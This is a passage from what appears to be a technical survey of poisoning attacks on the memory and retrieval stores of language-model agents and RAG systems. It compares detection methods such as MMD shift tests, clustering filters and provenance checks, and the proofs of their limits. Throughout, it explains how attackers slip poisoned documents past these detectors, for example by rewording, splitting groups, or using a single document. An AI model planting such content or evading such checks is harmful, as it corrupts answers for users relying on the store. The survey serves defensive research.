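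Rewriting does much less against poison that is dangerous because of its meaning, since a faithful paraphrase of a false statement is still false. Gao and colleagues also ran their cases on Mem0, with 500 earlier records in memory. When retrieval used embeddings alone, about 21% of responses still matched the attacker's aim. When it combined embeddings with keyword search, the rate was 39% for Qwen3-32B and 43% for GPT-5.

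Poisoning was also less effective when the memory held more ordinary history. When Gao and colleagues increased the history from 50 to 500 records in Mem0 and a second system, MemGPT, the rate of corrupted responses fell by 11 to 25 percentage points. Accuracy on clean tasks also fell, by 1 to 8 points, probably because the added records competed with useful notes too. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a preprint, started each test with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation and found that poisoning still worked but was less effective in every memory system tested. The poison also made three of the systems, including Mem0, worse at recalling the ordinary conversations.

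Zou and colleagues found that the size of the store hardly mattered, but they built their poisoned texts to rank first for a known question. Poison that reaches the store through an agent's own notes is less precisely targeted, so legitimate notes can more easily push it out of the results.

### The cost to ordinary conversations

Bhowmik measured how much four defences harm users when there is no attack. The test used five long conversations from a public dataset, each cut to 150 turns, and 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each condition three times on Mem0. Two write-time defences, a search for suspicious phrases and a check of each entry's source, never rejected anything. The source check could not have rejected anything, because the conversations contain no information about origin.

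The third write-time defence asked a language model whether each turn looked like an attack. It blocked nine of 2,250 turns (0.4%) and used 1.5% more tokens. The fourth defence used a language model to judge each note at read time and used 3.0% more tokens. It had no detectable effect on accuracy. The estimated change was +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8).

However, accuracy does not capture all the harm done by removing notes. An outside annotator examined 50 of the notes that the read-time check had removed, and Bhowmik decided the four unclear cases. Only two removals were justified by the content of the note. Another 26 removed a note that was relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent often had other notes that were good enough.

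Small effects are also hard to detect because Mem0 can extract different notes from the same conversation. This changed accuracy on a single conversation by up to nine percentage points, even with defences that blocked nothing. Accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the language-model check on turns, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit because blocking one turn changes the notes that Mem0 extracts from later ones.

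None of the four defences scores embeddings. The closest evidence on how often an embedding detector would flag harmless entries is Gowda's false-positive rate of 9% to 14% with well-matched queries, more than 20 times the 0.4% for the language-model check. The comparison is rough because Gowda's rate is for synthetic entries, while the 0.4% is for turns of real conversation. Running the embedding detector on Bhowmik's conversations would give a fairer comparison and would also test it on the notes that answer recent questions.

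A detector's false-positive rate can change greatly when it is tested on ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a preprint, retested a detector that monitors an agent's actions instead of embeddings. The earlier false-positive rate came from sessions in which a defence had stopped the poison. In the new test, agents running on 13 models had to recall legitimate facts, such as deadlines, and email them to a team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email. An agent leaking data would take the same two steps and change only the recipient's address, which the detector does not check.

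## Tests for unusual groups of documents and shifts in a collection

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, fragments of a false message could pass write-time checks because each one looked harmless alone. A defender can instead test many documents together. Documents written for one question tend to resemble one another, even if each has an ordinary embedding. Some tests compare a whole collection or upload batch with earlier documents, but researchers have hardly tried these on poisoned documents. Other tests look for small, tight groups. Researchers have tried these more often, but mostly on documents already retrieved for a query.

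### Three ways to measure a shift

The simplest method compares the average embedding before and after an update. If n stored documents have the average μ, and m new ones have the average ν, the overall average moves by

Δ = m(ν − μ) / (n + m).

Two collections can differ even if their averages are the same. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the old documents are at −1 and 1, and the new ones are both at 0. Both averages are 0, but the new documents are closer together.

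Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a difference because it compares pairs of documents. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a preprint, gives a standard estimate. For old embeddings x₁ to x_n and new embeddings y₁ to y_m, it is

MMD² = [1 / n(n−1)] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / m(m−1)] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / nm] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j).

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both groups come from the same source, the result should be close to zero. In the example, with σ = 1, the result is 0.02 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.28. The defender can calibrate the threshold on pairs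 of clean batches.

The defender can also train a classifier to tell old documents from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), a peer-reviewed study, describes the procedure in five steps:

1. The defender takes equal numbers of old and new documents and labels each one as old or new.
2. The defender shuffles them and splits them into a training set and a test set.
3. A classifier learns from the training set to predict the labels.
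4. The defender measures the classifier's accuracy on the test set.
5. If the accuracy is well above 50%, the defender concludes that the two groups differ.

When there is no difference, the accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about √(1/4t), where t is the number of test documents. With 1,000 test documents, the accuracy would exceed about 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time. With 20, that limit is about 68%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), a preprint, describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets because the defender can't use all the documents to measure accuracy.

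### How a large collection hides ten documents

Suppose an attacker adds ten poisoned documents to a store of 100,000 and every embedding has length 1. Two such embeddings can be at most 2 apart, so the average embedding can move by at most 2 × 10 / 100,010, or about 0.0002. It would move that far only if all the legitimate documents had the same embedding and all the poisoned ones pointed the opposite way.

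In a more realistic case, the average embedding has a length of 0.5, and the ten poisoned documents are identical and as close to the average as a typical document. Each is then about 0.87 from the average, and together they move it by 0.00009. If 1,000 unrelated legitimate documents arrived on the same day, chance differences among them would move it by about 0.00027, three times as far.

Testing one upload batch at a time reduces the dilution. With the same assumptions, ten poisoned documents in a batch of B shift the batch's average by 8.7 / B, while the average of a clean batch typically differs from the collection's by 0.87 / √B:

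| Documents in the batch | Shift from ten poisoned documents | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.0087 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.00087 | 0.0087 |

The ten documents exceed the chance difference only in batches of fewer than 100. A single poisoned document never does.

Dilution also weakens the other two tests. If poison makes up a share ε of a batch and the rest resembles the old documents, MMD² is only ε² times its value for a batch of pure poison. For ten poisoned documents in 1,000, that is one ten-thousandth. A classifier that recognised all ten but had to guess about the rest could reach only 50.5% accuracy, which guessing alone could easily produce.

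Tests on small batches have a different problem, because real uploads are rarely random samples. When a company launches a product, someone may upload 20 manuals about it at once, and their average embedding will be far from the collection's. A test sensitive enough to detect ten poisoned documents in a batch of 20 would probably flag the manuals too. An attacker can also avoid the test by spreading the poisoned documents over many batches.

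### Monitoring for honest changes

Shift tests are better suited to detecting ordinary changes in data than poisoning, because they work when many items change together and a poisoning attack may add only a handful. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), a preprint, covers MMD as a way to detect when malware has changed so much that a classifier trained on older samples may need retraining. Some commercial monitoring products track embeddings for similar reasons.

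The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. If the collection has shifted for legitimate reasons, the operator can retrain the model or recalculate what counts as normal. After a poisoning attack, the operator has to find the responsible documents, which a single number for the whole collection does not identify. Recalculating what counts as normal would then make matters worse, because the calculation would include the poisoned documents.

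*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applies MMD to batches of queries sent by people trying to copy a language model. These attackers presumably send many queries, so dilution is less of a problem. For documents injected into a store, the only published measurements appear to be Pathak and Sharma's tests of batch statistics on coordinated uploads, which the next section covers. The doubts about collection-wide tests therefore rest mainly on calculations like those above.

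### TrustRAG: splitting the retrieved passages in two

A clustering method can avoid dilution by comparing each document with only a few others. In the preprint *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) plotted the embeddings of passages retrieved for a sample question, including one to five poisoned ones. Several poisoned passages formed a tight cluster, but a single one lay among the clean passages.

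Their filter divides the retrieved passages, usually five, into two groups with k-means, which picks two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The filter then checks how similar the passages within a group are, using thresholds of 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. The ROUGE-L check protects clean passages that end up in a group with a single poisoned one. In a second stage, a language model compares the remaining passages with information from its training.

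The results below are for Natural Questions. The F1 scores and the share of clean passages kept are for the clustering stage with the SimCSE encoder, and the attack success rates are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Poisoned passages added | F1 | Clean passages kept | Attack success, no defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.975 | – | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.926 | 92% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
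| 3 | 0.943 | 92% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.849 | 89% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.031 | 86% | 73% | 50% | 9% |

Clustering works well with two or more poisoned passages but almost completely fails to find a single one. Across three question sets and three encoders, the F1 score for one poisoned passage was between 0.02 and 0.10. This is partly because Zhou and colleagues chose to leave a lone passage to the language model. Without the wording check, the score for Natural Questions rose to 0.36, but the filter then kept only 55% of the clean passages. The language model provides most of the protection against a single poisoned passage.

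The filter also discarded between 12% and 33% of clean passages when there was no attack, depending on the question set and encoder. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly in most tests, presumably because the remaining passages often contained the answer.

The filter's effectiveness also depends on how the poison is worded. On the HotpotQA questions, the filter reduced the share of poison among the retrieved passages from 100% to zero in the standard attack with five passages. When the researchers used more varied prompts to write the five passages, the share fell only from 88% to 50%. The complete defence still limited the attack's success rate to 18%, but the language-model stage alone limited it to 22%, so clustering contributed little.

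### GuardRAG: a different threshold for each question

Jiao and colleagues provide broader evidence that poisoned documents cluster. Their 900 cases from the first section cover 100 questions from each of three question sets under three attacks. The retrieved poisoned documents were closer to one another than to the clean documents in 896 cases, and they all fell into a single cluster in 862. The pattern was weakest on MS MARCO's web-search questions when the attacker had adjusted each passage to the retriever. In that setting, the average distance was 0.52 between poisoned documents and 0.63 between poisoned and clean ones, and the poisoned documents formed a single cluster in 82% of cases.

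However, all three attacks used five passages for the same question, and two were versions of PoisonedRAG. The comparison also doesn't show how often clean documents form equally tight clusters, which determines the number of false alarms.

GuardRAG, the detector built on this pattern, works as follows:

1. It retrieves ten documents instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
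2. It measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances.
3. It finds the largest gap between consecutive distances and uses the midpoint as the clustering threshold. If the midpoint is above 0.702, it does not cluster the documents.
4. It starts with each document as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance, until that distance exceeds the threshold.
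5. It scores every cluster of at least three documents and removes the one with the highest score.

The score for a cluster C is

S(C) = cos(q, μ_C) × log(|C| + 1) / (d_C + ε),

where q is the question's embedding, μ_C the centre of the cluster, |C| the number of documents in it, d_C their average distance from the centre, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large, tight cluster close to the question therefore scores highest. There is no minimum score, so if any cluster of three or more forms, the detector always removes one.

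In one example, five poisoned documents had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.32 and 0.36, and the other five documents had distances of at least 0.61. The threshold was 0.49, and the detector removed all five poisoned documents and no others. In another example, about which county a town belongs to, the largest gap gave a threshold of 0.697, just below the limit. Five poisoned and four correct documents merged into one cluster, and the detector removed all nine. The model still answered correctly, but the only remaining document was irrelevant, so the answer probably came from the model's training.

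Against the standard PoisonedRAG attack with five passages, GuardRAG removed all the poisoned documents on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and 95% on MS MARCO. It also removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the clean documents, respectively. With Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded for 2% to 8% of questions. When the attacker split the five passages into groups of three and two with different content, GuardRAG still removed 99% of them, presumably because the two groups were close enough to merge.

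Agreement among honest documents is a greater problem. In a separate test without poison, GuardRAG removed 11% of the retrieved documents, and the model answered 90% of questions correctly. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 36%, and accuracy fell to 72%. Successive drafts of a company report could cause the same problem.

GuardRAG can remove a lone poisoned document only if it happens to merge with at least two clean ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes unreliable when the retriever returns only a few poisoned documents, but they do not report a result for a single poisoned document.

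### When clean documents agree

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a preprint by a different team from the Li and colleagues cited earlier, measured more directly how hard it is to separate poison from honest agreement. Their filter, CoordGuard, calculates a weight for each pair of retrieved passages:

W_ij = cos(p_i, p_j) × min{cos(q, p_i), cos(q, p_j)}.

The filter gives each pair of passages a weight, which is high only if the two passages are similar to each other and both are close to the question. It links pairs with unusually high weights and scores the resulting groups. Across seven encoders, the score distinguished poisoned retrievals from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.74. Clean passages about the same person or event are also similar to each other and to the question.

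The researchers tested the filter on Natural Questions with three poisoned passages per question, counting only questions for which the retriever returned at least one poisoned passage. Removing the highest-scoring group, if there was one, reduced the attack's success rate from 58% to 17%. But the filter also removed a group for 90% of clean questions, and accuracy on these fell from 33% to 19%. With another encoder and a threshold meant to leave 80% of clean questions untouched, accuracy was 32%, but the attack succeeded 33% of the time.

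Li and colleagues also ran TrustRAG's clustering stage on their attack, which succeeded for 31% of questions. In Zhou and colleagues' own test with three poisoned passages, the attack success rate was 3%. The two tests used different answering models, but Li and colleagues' passages also varied more in wording, which may have helped them pass TrustRAG's wording check.

In a further experiment, they kept the question and the clean passages fixed and changed only the number of poisoned ones:

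| Poisoned passages | Attack success, no defence | With CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 7% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |

The filter was weakest against a single poisoned passage, as expected, but it still prevented more than half of those attacks. A lone passage cannot form a group, so it must often have been grouped with clean passages on the same subject. CoordGuard removes about half of all retrieved passages on average, so it is likely to remove some lone poisoned passages along with good evidence.

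### Looking for groups before anyone asks a question

When a document is stored, the detector does not have the question. Li and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this matters, because they also tested their score without the terms for similarity to the question. When they set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean questions, the attack succeeded 37% of the time with those terms and 49% without them. More than half of the filter's benefit at that threshold came from using the question.

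A write-time detector also has to search the whole store for suspicious groups, instead of five or ten passages. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tried this on six collections, the largest with 5.4 million documents. Its method scans a database before the system goes into use. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It then flags every set of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

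Removing the weaker links is essential. Without that step, the method flagged more than 99% of clean documents in the two collections where the researchers tested this. The full method did much better against the standard PoisonedRAG attack, which added five documents for each of 100 questions:

| Collection | Documents | Poison missed | False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
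| SciFact | 5,183 | 0% | 0.1% | about 5 |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 6.0% | 1.1% | about 95 |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 4.4% | 0.8% | about 460 |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 9.6% | 1.8% | about 48,000 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1.0% | 4.0% | about 209,000 |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 13.0% | 3.4% | about 184,000 |

Recall stays high even in the largest collections, so the method avoids the dilution that affects shift tests. But in the Natural Questions collection, fewer than 1% of the flagged documents are poisoned (about 450 of 48,000). Staff could not review that many, so the defender would have to delete every flagged document automatically.

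Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because other documents contain the same information. The retriever found a useful document for 65.7% of ordinary questions on average, down from 66.0%. They also wrote questions about clean documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. For these, the share of source documents retrieved fell from 94% to 85%, so the loss is larger for less common questions. A company's store may have less repetition than Wikipedia, and deleting the only copy of a contract would be more serious.

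The method also depends heavily on the encoder. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the poisoned documents with a version of Contriever trained on search data, 42% with the original Contriever and 93% with another encoder, ANCE. An attacker who knew the details of the method and made the poisoned documents less alike raised the average share missed to 96%. This also weakened the attack, whose success rate without any defence fell from 49% to 39%.

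An attacker can also avoid detection by adding only one or two documents, because CleanBase needs at least three to form a group. On FiQA, attacks with two poisoned documents per question still succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 42% for attacks with five.

If an attacker uploads three similar documents on different days, a check at write time may not detect the group until the third arrives. The system would then have to remove the first two from the store, and users might already have received them. But a scan of the store can find groups that a read-time filter misses because their documents are not retrieved together. When Li and colleagues placed their three poisoned passages in the searchable collection, instead of adding them directly to the candidates for each question, all three reached the top five for only 20% of questions.

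## Proofs of what write-time detection can guarantee, and tests of its limits

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Two preprints from 2026 contain such proofs, and their results seem to conflict. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda proves that an attacker who lowers an entry's alarm score also makes the entry less similar to the question it targets. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma conclude that no check at write time can stop a coordinated group of documents at an acceptable false-positive rate.

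### Why the alarm score follows the similarity

Gowda's theorem is about a simpler version of the detector that missed most of the poison in the memory experiments. In this version, the alarm score depends only on the entry's similarity to the nearest recent query, and not on its average similarity to all of them. For a new entry with embedding e, let q* be the nearest recent query, and let

R(e) = cos(e, q*) and D(e) = g(R(e)).

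R measures how well the entry matches that query, and D is the alarm score. The function g can be any smooth function that always increases with R. In the simplest case, D equals R.

The gradient of a score, written ∇, points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If an attacker moves the embedding by a small amount δ, the score changes by about the dot product of δ and the gradient. The chain rule of calculus gives

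∇D(e) = g′(R(e)) ∇R(e),

where g′ is the slope of g. It follows that

δ · ∇D(e) = g′(R(e)) × (δ · ∇R(e)).

Since the slope is positive, a small movement that lowers D also lowers R. For example, if g squares R and R is 0.80, the slope is 1.6, so a movement that lowers D by 0.016 lowers R by about 0.01. Gowda calls this gradient coupling.

The theorem has a converse. If an alarm score does not always rise with R, an attacker could in principle move from some embedding to another that is closer to the query but has a lower alarm score. Outlier tests such as Mahalanobis distance have this weakness because they do not measure closeness to queries. But the proof does not show that the new embedding would score below the alarm threshold in use, or that any text has that embedding.

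Coupling alone does not stop an attack either, because an entry can become somewhat less similar to its target question and still rank as high. In Pathak and Sharma's collection, poison needed a similarity of about 0.68 to reach the top ten for its target question, so a detector with a threshold of 0.75 would accept poison at 0.70. The defender would have to lower the threshold to 0.68 to close this gap, but the detector would then flag every legitimate document that could enter the top ten for that question.

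### When detection is certain

*MEMSAD* also gives a condition under which the detector is supposed to be certain to flag a poisoned entry. Let s_p be the entry's similarity to the victim's query, and let s_b be the highest similarity between that query and any legitimate calibration entry. If the alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the average legitimate score, the condition is

s_p − s_b > 2σ + η,

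where σ is the standard deviation of the legitimate scores, and η allows for the error that comes from calibrating on a small sample. If s_b is 0.50 and σ and η are both 0.04, the detector should catch any poison with a similarity above 0.62. By Gowda's formula, η is about one standard deviation with 50 calibration entries and half that with 200, at 95% confidence.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

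- The list of recent queries includes the victim's query.
- That query is not unusual compared with the other recent queries.
- The poison is closer to the query than any legitimate calibration entry, by the margin in the formula.

The coupling theorem also assumes that the attacker can change an embedding only continuously.

The first assumption excludes attacks with a secret trigger, as well as any question that the user has not asked recently.

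Even when all the stated assumptions hold, the detector can miss the poison. The proof implicitly assumes that s_b is about as high as the alarm threshold, which is false if the memory contains nothing relevant to the victim's question. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, σ is 0.05, and no legitimate entry has a similarity above 0.30 to the question. Poison with a similarity of 0.60 exceeds s_b by 0.30, which easily meets the condition, but its score can still be below 0.70. Requiring s_b to be close to the threshold would repair the proof for the simpler detector, but the proof would then not cover attacks on subjects that are new to the memory.

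Gowda's results contain a similar discrepancy. After an attacker had reworded the poisoned entries of the MINJA attack, the gap was 0.13 and the condition required only 0.08, so the detector should have caught them. It missed 80% of them. The gap may be an average that hides smaller gaps for individual entries, but the detector in the experiment also used a different score from the one in the theorem. Its score is half the highest similarity and half the average similarity, and these can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

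| | Similarity to the victim's query | Similarity to each of three other queries | Highest | Average | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| After the change | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The entry has moved closer to the victim's query, but its alarm score has fallen. With a threshold of 0.50, it would now pass. Gowda acknowledges that the link is weaker for this score and tries to restore it by assuming that the gradients of the two halves do not point strongly away from each other. That assumption is too weak, because the two gradients would have to be parallel to guarantee that any movement lowering the alarm score also lowers the similarity.

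### Why rewording gets through

An attacker who submits text can change its embedding only by changing the words, and each change makes the embedding jump. The coupling theorem relies on gradients, which describe very small movements, so it does not apply to these jumps.

Gowda puts a limit on their size instead. If replacing one word with a synonym moves the embedding by at most ε, then r replacements change both the alarm score and the similarity by at most rε. In the experiments, ε was about 0.004 and the attacker replaced up to 5.1 words per entry on average, which gives a limit of about 0.02.

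Such a small change can help an attacker only if the entry is near the threshold. An entry more than 0.02 above it will still trigger the alarm, but one 0.01 above it may pass and will probably keep its rank, because few entries are likely to be close enough behind to overtake it. The attacker therefore benefits mainly when the entry is more similar to the query than it needs to be to keep its rank. With the simpler score, if the victim's query remains the nearest recent query, the alarm score equals the similarity, so no rewording can lower one without lowering the other.

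The published test also makes rewording look more effective than it was. The detector missed all the reworded AgentPoison entries, but it had also missed every AgentPoison entry in the main experiment. For InjecMEM, rewording reduced recall from 20% to zero. An extended detector that also compares sequences of characters raised recall to 40%.

Gowda also proves that finding the smallest successful edit is NP-hard for one class of encoders, so no known method solves every case quickly. This gives little protection because an attacker doesn't need the smallest edit. A simple search that replaced one word at a time found a successful edit in most cases.

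Proofs about groups of documents depend on the attacker's choices too. Jin and colleagues derive upper limits on both error rates of CleanBase, which flags groups of at least three similar documents. Their limit on the share of poison missed is never lower than 1 − p³, where p is the probability that two poisoned documents for the same question are similar enough to stay linked. If p is 0.9, the proof can't rule out that the detector misses 27% of the poison, and an attacker can reduce p by making the documents less alike.

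The proven limit on the false-positive rate can be too high to guarantee anything. Jin and colleagues give an example in which similarities follow a normal distribution, so about 0.6% of unrelated pairs exceed the threshold. With the 500 poisoned documents used in their experiments, the formula would then allow a false-positive rate above 100%. The measured average was 1.9%.

### A limit on detectors that see only embeddings

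Pathak and Sharma instead study what a write-time detector can never do. Their attacker adds ten documents aimed at one question, each harmless enough to pass their gate based on sentinel queries. In their main collection of 100,000 documents, the attacker's documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. In a test with real text, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, and never without the poison. The claim was a meaningless code, which would not conflict with what the model learned in training, so a false statement about a familiar subject might succeed less often.

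Their proof covers every detector that uses only the embeddings of the documents in an upload and the sentinel queries. Such a detector does not know which question the attacker is targeting or what users will ask. The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(A, B) = max_F |A(F) − B(F)|.

A is the distribution of attack uploads, B is that of legitimate ones, and F is any set of possible uploads. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, suppose that a detector can see only how similar the documents in an upload are to one another:

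| Similarity within the upload (invented) | Legitimate uploads | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 25% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 50% | 45% |

The largest difference is 5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.05.

The proof is short. Any detector divides the possible uploads into those it flags and those it accepts. If F is the set it flags, its recall is A(F) and its false-positive rate is B(F). By definition, these two probabilities cannot differ by more than the distance, so

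recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV(A, B).

The same limit applies to a detector that makes some decisions at random, because it is an average of detectors that don't. At a distance of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can be at most 6%.

A detector may do worse than this. In the example, a detector that flags one in twenty of the high-similarity uploads would have a false-positive rate of 1% but catch only 1.25% of the attacks.

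The formula holds for any two distributions, so we can learn little about poisoning from it alone. If the distance between attacks and legitimate uploads were 0.95, a nearly perfect detector might be possible. Pathak and Sharma's conclusion depends on their evidence that the distance is close to zero.

### Checking whole uploads

The researchers' first evidence comes from two measures of each upload: how similar its documents are to one another, and how often they would be retrieved for the same sentinels. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of real single-topic uploads.

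The similarity measure detected every poisoned document in the simplest version of the attack. When the attacker adapted to both measures and the gate, the poison still took an average of 4.5 of the top ten places. This number did not fall when the researchers allowed false-positive rates of up to 10%, and it reached zero only at a setting that flagged every legitimate upload. With one-fifth as many sentinels, the poison took about 8.8 places, and in a second collection of general web documents it took 7.8.

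The measures also require the system to compare all the documents in an upload. Large stores often divide documents among several servers, and a server that receives only one document from a group cannot detect the group.

Pathak and Sharma repeated the test with five encoders:

| Encoder | Average similarity between queries | Single poisoned documents that passed the gate | Top-ten places taken despite all checks |
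|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.06 | 61% | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 0.36 | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 0.42 | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 0.72 | 78% | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 0.74 | 9% | 9.3 |

The second column shows how narrow a cone the embeddings occupy. The attack worked with both the narrowest and the widest cones. With E5-large, the gate stopped 91% of single poisoned documents, but the attacker who used ten documents took more places than with any other encoder.

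The main experiment also used BGE-large, but the poison took 4.5 places there, compared with 8.8 in the five-encoder test. The researchers attribute the difference to recalibrating every threshold for the new test, so the exact numbers depend heavily on calibration. The five-encoder test shows that the attack can pass these particular checks, but it does not measure the distance between attacks and legitimate uploads, which would determine whether a better check could exist.

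### Can a trained classifier tell them apart?

Pathak and Sharma looked for a better check by training a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs included the similarities within each upload, the spread of the embeddings, the number of sentinels each document reached, and the distance to the nearest sentinels.

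The classifier perfectly separated attacks from ordinary uploads (AUROC 1.00), which included random topics, unusually similar documents, and real niche topics that few sentinels covered. However, it had learned to recognise where the attacks were. Unlike the ordinary uploads, the attacks lay in regions far from most sentinels.

The researchers then created legitimate uploads in the same regions by taking groups of real documents on one topic and moving their embeddings there. They assumed that a company adding documents on a specialised new subject would produce something similar. The classifier's AUROC for distinguishing attacks from these matched uploads was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. On a mixture of ordinary and matched uploads, with the threshold set to 1% false positives, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads.

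### How often matched uploads occur

The figure of 4.2% depends on how many matched uploads the mixture contained. Suppose that a share w of legitimate uploads looks exactly like attacks, and that the detector recognises all the others. To catch a share r of the attacks, it has to flag the same share of the lookalikes, which gives a false-positive rate of r × w. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the highest possible recall is therefore 1% divided by w:

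| Share of legitimate uploads that look like attacks | Highest recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Pathak and Sharma do not state what share of their mixture was matched uploads. But if the classifier flagged 1% of all legitimate uploads and 3.8% of the matched ones, that share was at most about 26%. A share of 26% would limit recall to 3.8%, close to the measured 4.2%. If matched uploads had made up only 1% of the mixture, with the same attacks and the same kinds of legitimate upload, a detector could have caught nearly all the attacks.

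Nobody has measured how common such uploads are. Jin and colleagues' scan gives a very rough idea, because it flagged an average of 1.9% of real documents for belonging to a tight group. If 1.9% of uploads looked like attacks, recall could be as high as 53%. The scan did not also require the groups to be far from the usual queries, which would make the share smaller. It also used finished public collections, and a company that often adds documents about new products might have a larger share.

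The false alarms would also be concentrated on specialised new subjects, because a detector that reached 100% recall in the last row of the table would do so by flagging every upload on such a subject. These may be the documents the company most needs to add, since the store has few others like them. Staff could review them by hand if there were only a few per month, so the limit is less serious for a small store than for one that accepts thousands of uploads a day.

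### What the classifier's failure does not prove

A trained classifier can show that two distributions differ but not that they are identical, because another classifier might find a difference that it missed. Its performance therefore sets a lower limit on the distance between them. Pathak and Sharma incorrectly argue that the best trained classifier sets an upper limit on what any write-time detector can achieve. Their classifier received summary measurements instead of the full embeddings, so it could not use any pattern that those measurements left out.

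They also give a geometric argument for their conclusion. Rotating a group of embeddings changes its position but preserves every similarity within it. If a rotated group of real documents can serve as the attack, no measurement taken only within the group can distinguish it from the original. The argument is correct, but it does not cover measurements that depend on position, and it assumes that an attacker can find text for the rotated embeddings. Pathak and Sharma tested a version of the attack made of real text and report that the classifier also could not separate it from matched uploads. The matched uploads were still embeddings without text, so no test has compared real attack documents with real legitimate documents from the same region.

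Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, a preprint, used real text on both sides. They had a language model write six passages in support of each false answer, using varied wording. They then flagged passages whose embeddings were too similar, and tested the same limit on pairs of legitimate passages about the same topic:

| Cosine similarity limit | Poisoned groups flagged | Legitimate pairs flagged |
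|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable because one counts groups and the other counts pairs. Six passages form 15 pairs, so if 1.8% of legitimate pairs exceed the limit, up to 27% of legitimate groups of six could contain such a pair. If one pair is enough for the filter to flag a group, recall at a limit of 0.95 is still at least 59 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The total variation distance for these attacks would then be at least 0.59, which is far from zero.

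Lee and Kim's attacker avoided repeating words but did not try to spread out the embeddings, whereas Pathak and Sharma's attacker adapted to the detector, so the distance depends on the attack. A detector can be useful against careless attackers even if it cannot stop a well-informed one. But a false-positive rate of up to 27% would be far too high for most stores.

The bound also does not apply to a detector that reads the text or checks where a document came from. Two uploads with identical embeddings can differ in source, such as an employee and an anonymous account, or in content, such as a correct and a false refund period. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge this, but they found that a filter based on how predictable the text is caught none of their fluent poisoned documents, so reading the text does not always help.

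Pathak and Sharma designed both the gate and the attack that defeats it. In the preprint that introduced the gate, they had already excluded attacks on single questions and attacks by groups of documents. They then tested the gate against these attacks, and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was. But the two preprints share a main collection, a main encoder and nearly the same sentinels, so they are not independent evidence. Another team would need to repeat the classifier test, preferably with records of what a real organisation uploads.

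### Watching which queries retrieve new documents

Pathak and Sharma's alternative is a read-time detector that calculates what share of a query's top results entered the store recently and counts how many different queries retrieve the same new documents. Legitimate documents on a new topic should appear for many questions about that topic, while the attacker's documents appear for hardly any question except their target.

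The researchers attacked 300 questions and added 300 legitimate uploads on various topics. The detector caught all the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since it missed none of the 300 attacks, its true recall under the same conditions is probably at least 98.8%.

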